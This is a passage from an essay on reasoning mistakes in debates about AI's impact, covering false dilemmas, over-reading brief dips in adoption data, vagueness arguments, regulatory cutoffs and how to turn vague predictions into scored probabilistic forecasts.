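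People were therefore grouping ratings together, though they drew the line at about two stars, below the middle of the scale. The average rating still influenced their judgments most. The low value of one-star ratings suggests that a single bad experience counts for a lot. Ocean estimated that a well-reviewed parenting book would need eight new five-star ratings to offset one new one-star rating. If people judge AI in a similar way, one embarrassing error could outweigh many ordinary successes.

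### How both sides stay right

A single counterexample is enough to refute "AI changes everything" or "AI changes nothing." Both claims are false, so each side can always find an example that refutes the other. Taking a refutation of one claim as proof of the other is a false dilemma, an argument that offers two options as if there were no others.

In late 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided people who write about AI into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* describes how each camp listed the other's failed predictions. The sceptics had said that AI could handle text but not images, then images but not video, without admitting how fast it was improving. The enthusiasts had said that AI would soon stop making things up and that GPT-5 would be out by the summer of 2024,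 but it came out in August 2025. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows that the camp that made it is right.

Newton's division also leaves out Karpf's actual view that AI is dangerous partly because it doesn't work as advertised. Karpf compares AI with ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire. Police departments spent millions of dollars on it, and a 2024 audit found that it wasted New York officers' time. An unreliable system can still do harm if enough institutions depend on it.

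The neurologist Steven Novella suggests in *The AI Conundrum* (2025) that people disagree about AI partly because they look at different evidence. Someone who reads science news sees AI doing months of research in hours, while someone who asks a chatbot for facts sees it invent them. Once people settle on a view, they can easily find more support for it.

*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the MIT research behind the 95% figure also found staff using their own chatbot accounts for everyday work at over nine in ten companies, though only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions. Whether "companies are using AI" therefore depends on whether use by staff without permission counts.

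### The Apollo chart of September 2025

People also treat a delay as proof that a claim was wrong, especially when the claim has no date. In September 2025, Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a chart titled *AI adoption rates starting to decline for larger firms*. It averaged the latest six rounds of the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey to smooth out noise. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the share using AI had dropped from about 13.5% to about 12% in two months.

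Sløk reasonably wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown", but others went further. The headline of Lichtenberg (2025), *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, described big companies as "backpedaling on error-prone AI". Wilkins wrote that if a corporate AI revolution was under way, it wasn't showing up in the data, and that the drop could be the start of "a steep slope toward the bottom".

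The Bureau's figure for large firms rose steadily through 2026. If use had kept falling by 0.75 points a month, it would have reached zero around the end of that year. The Bureau had broadened its question in the meantime, so the later figures can't show whether the dip was real. Some firms may well have stopped using AI in their products that summer while using it more in the office. But a continuing collapse would have shown up under either wording.

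Kahn pointed out that the dip might be a blip, and looked at better evidence from the same survey, which also asked whether firms expected to use AI in the next six months. Expected use had not dipped, though it had levelled off below its late 2023 and early 2024 level. The smallest firms were also still increasing their use. Together, these figures suggested that expectations had been too high, a much weaker conclusion than that companies were giving up. A month later, *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), from Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective, carried the opposite message in its subtitle, "Gen AI fast-tracks into the enterprise".

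A fall of 1.5 points can be the start of a collapse, and Wilkins could have turned out to be right. The mistake was to infer the final outcome from two months of data, when the same dip could have come before either success or failure. Novella recalls a colleague who expected the early internet to fade like CB radio, the two-way radio craze of the 1970s. The crash of internet shares would have seemed to confirm that prediction.

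Enthusiasts have the opposite habit of never counting a delay against a prediction. Karpf expects people to give Hinton full credit for his five-year forecast about radiologists even if it takes ten or twenty years to come true. He also notes that Elon Musk has promised fully self-driving cars for more than a decade, and that such promises help attract investors. Karpf therefore judges failed predictions more harshly when the people who made them have more money and power. That is a sensible way to decide whom to watch, but a person's wealth has no bearing on whether a particular forecast is true.

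### When "it's always gradual" is the mistake

Surveilled criticizes the AI debate as binary, then argues that history shows any new technology is unlikely to be as disruptive as either side expects. That conclusion is too strong. History is good evidence that change usually takes time, but gradual change can still be enormous. The industrial revolution took generations, and most people would call it a major disruption.

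A curve can also be so steep that calling it gradual doesn't help anyone planning around it. At mathematicians' previous record pace, about two of the most-discussed open problems would have been solved in six months, but 32 were. Each result took time to find, and a chart of them would rise in small steps, but a doctoral student who chose a thesis problem in the spring could have found it solved by autumn.

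Some relationships do have thresholds, and a yes-or-no split fits those better than a straight line does. Suppose a tool is worthless below average reliability and fully useful above it, with reliability following a bell curve. The correlation between reliability and usefulness is 0.80, because a straight line fits a step badly. If the researcher splits reliability at the right point, the correlation rises to 1. But if the split is one standard deviation too high, the correlation drops to 0.43, much worse than not splitting. Anyone claiming a threshold therefore needs evidence of where it is.

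MacCallum and colleagues similarly ask psychologists who sort people into types to test whether distinct groups exist rather than assume it. For AI, this would mean showing that outcomes change sharply at some level of ability. In the accounting example, the accountant's hours fell steeply but smoothly as the agent became more reliable, until the firm stopped checking the agent's work. The sharp change came from that decision, which each firm could make at a different level of reliability.

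Averages across a whole economy can hide severe harm to a small group of people. The number of American travel agents fell by about 59,000, or nearly half, between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Those losses were fewer than one in every 2,000 American jobs, so they would hardly have shown on a chart of total employment. Likewise, even if most firms report no change in employment, a 23-year-old may still struggle to find a first programming job.

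### Blurred boundaries

Another mistake is to argue that two things aren't really different because there is no sharp line between them. Philosophers call this the continuum fallacy, which is related to the ancient puzzle of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then you could take grains until only one was left and still have a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that people use words like "heap" successfully all the time, which is partly why most theorists think the argument has a flaw they can find.

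The same argument can be made about AI. A firm that uses AI for none of its working hours has not been transformed by it, and nobody would say that using it for an extra 0.1% of hours could transform a firm. By that reasoning, after a thousand such steps, a firm in which AI does everything has not been transformed either. This is absurd, but nobody can point to the step that went wrong.

Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003) uses baldness as an example. Some people are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and others are borderline cases. "Transformed by AI" is vague in the same way. By 2005 the internet had clearly transformed American travel agencies and clearly had not transformed furniture shops, although it would be hard to say exactly when the travel agencies began to count as transformed.

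Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Fallacy of Gray*, describes people who notice that nothing is purely black or white and conclude that all greys are the same. His example is someone who, told that the odds against something are astronomical, replies that there is still a chance. The equivalent in the AI debate is to say that because nobody can predict the future, a forecast of human-level AI within two years is no better or worse than a forecast of 2100. Both are uncertain, but one may be far more likely, and someone choosing a career would want to know which.

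The dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises the same issue. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people would argue over whether a given system qualified as AGI. But a system that could do 95% of office jobs would still be different from the chatbots of 2023. The two also argue that businesses would respond slowly to such a system, a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

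### Decisions that need a cutoff

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a legislature passes a bill, even though beliefs can come in degrees. In September 2025, Kahn reported that Anthropic had endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which would require the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It became law later that month. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it can treat two almost identical models differently if one falls just below the cutoff. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but the law needs one so that companies know whether it applies to them.

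Releasing a model also requires a cutoff. Suppose a company thinks there is a small chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of damage, and delaying the release to find and fix it would cost $10 million. If the company only wants to minimise the expected cost, it should delay when the chance of the flaw is above 1%, since 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. It should therefore release the model at 0.8% and wait at 1.2%.

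The company should still record the probability with the decision. If someone later finds the flaw would cause $5 billion of damage, the cutoff drops to 0.2%, and the company should have delayed a model it had judged at 0.8%. If the safety report recorded only "safe", readers couldn't tell that the decision needed another look.

A company can sometimes divide a binary decision into smaller ones. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, so it had some evidence about misuse before each larger release. This works less well when the early versions are too weak to reveal the dangers of later ones.

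### Rewriting the claim

"AI will change everything" becomes testable once it has five parts:

- a population, such as American adults or German hospitals
- a measure, including who collects the figures and what question they ask
- an amount
- a date
- a probability

No single claim of this kind covers "everything", so it makes sense to write the ones that matter for a decision. Someone in 1995 who believed the internet would change everything could have written these four.

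| Population | Measure | Amount | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Share who use the internet | At least 50% | 2000 | True: 52% |
| American shops | Share of retail sales made online | At least 10% | 2010 | False: about 4.5% |
| American shops | Share of retail sales made online | At least 10% | 2020 | True: about 12%, even before the pandemic closed shops |
| American newspapers | Yearly advertising income | Below $25bn | 2005 | False: $49bn |

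The two claims about shops differ only in their dates. The online share rose from 4.7% in early 2011 to 14.8% in early 2021, according to Commerce Department figures that Ocean cites, so the same prediction was far off in one decade and right in the next. The Census Bureau didn't start publishing this measure until after 1995, so the forecaster would have had to describe it carefully enough for someone else to recognise it later.

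To estimate a probability, the forecaster could start from a comparable technology. About 14% of adults had internet access in 1995. To reach 50% in five years along a logistic curve, the internet would have needed a speed, b in the earlier formula, of about 0.36 a year. Computers at work had gone from 25% to 46% between 1984 and 1993, a speed of only 0.10. Because the internet would have had to spread three and a half times as fast, a careful forecaster might have put the chance of reaching 50% by 2000 at 20%.

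Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An enthusiast who gave all four claims a 95% chance would have averaged 0.45, and so would a sceptic who gave them all 5%. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. A careful forecaster who gave them 20%, 15%, 60% and 10% would have scored 0.21.

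These four claims were chosen in hindsight, two true and two false, which is why the enthusiast and the sceptic tie. The careful forecaster's numbers are made up. The example does show how the score penalizes confident mistakes. It also shows a weakness in the careful approach, since most of the careful forecaster's penalty came from the first claim, where assuming that the internet would spread like the computer made a steep curve look unlikely.

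In Bick and colleagues' survey, about 17% of medical secretaries in the United States, who handle appointments and records, reported using generative AI. "AI will take over the medical front desk" could become a claim about what share of them will report using it in the same survey by the end of 2028.

Among all workers, generative AI use rose from 33% to 45% in the two years to mid-2026, a logistic growth rate of about 0.25 a year. At that rate, use among medical secretaries would rise from 17% to about 30% by the end of 2028. If the fall to 40.5% among all workers in August was real, the rate is lower and medical secretaries would reach about 25%. To reach 60% by then, their growth rate would have to be more than two and a half times that of all workers.

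Giving probabilities for several amounts is better than using one threshold, which would bring back the yes-or-no problem by counting both 39% and 12% as "below 40%". Someone who found this calculation reasonable might give a 65% chance of at least 25%, a 25% chance of at least 40% and a 7% chance of at least 60%. The starting figure of 17% could also easily be off by eight or nine points, because medical secretaries are about one American worker in 200 and the survey probably reached fewer than a hundred of them.

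We can't infer much about jobs from a claim about AI use, so jobs need a separate claim. "AI will replace medical secretaries" could become "the Bureau of Labor Statistics will count at least 20% fewer medical secretaries in 2031 than in 2026". The number of travel agents fell by about 4% a year after 2000, or just under 20% over five years. So the claim means that AI will reduce the number of medical secretaries about as fast as the internet and the airlines reduced the number of travel agents.

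The probability depends on two things people disagree about. One is whether AI that can do nearly all office work will arrive soon, say by the end of 2028. The other is how hospitals and clinics would respond.

| | Believer in rapid change | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2028 | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of a 20% fall in jobs if it arrives | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a 20% fall in jobs if it doesn't | 10% | 5% |
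| Overall chance of a 20% fall | 35% | 6% |

The believer's 35% is 0.5 × 0.6 plus 0.5 × 0.1. If the believer adopted the sceptic's view of either when such AI will arrive or how hospitals would respond, but kept their own view of the other, the answer would drop to about 12%. With these numbers, the two disagreements matter equally, and different evidence bears on each. METR's study of Anthropic is relevant to the date but of little help in predicting how hospitals would respond. Finding a few hospitals that have already given their appointment desks to AI and counting the secretaries a year later would be more useful for that.
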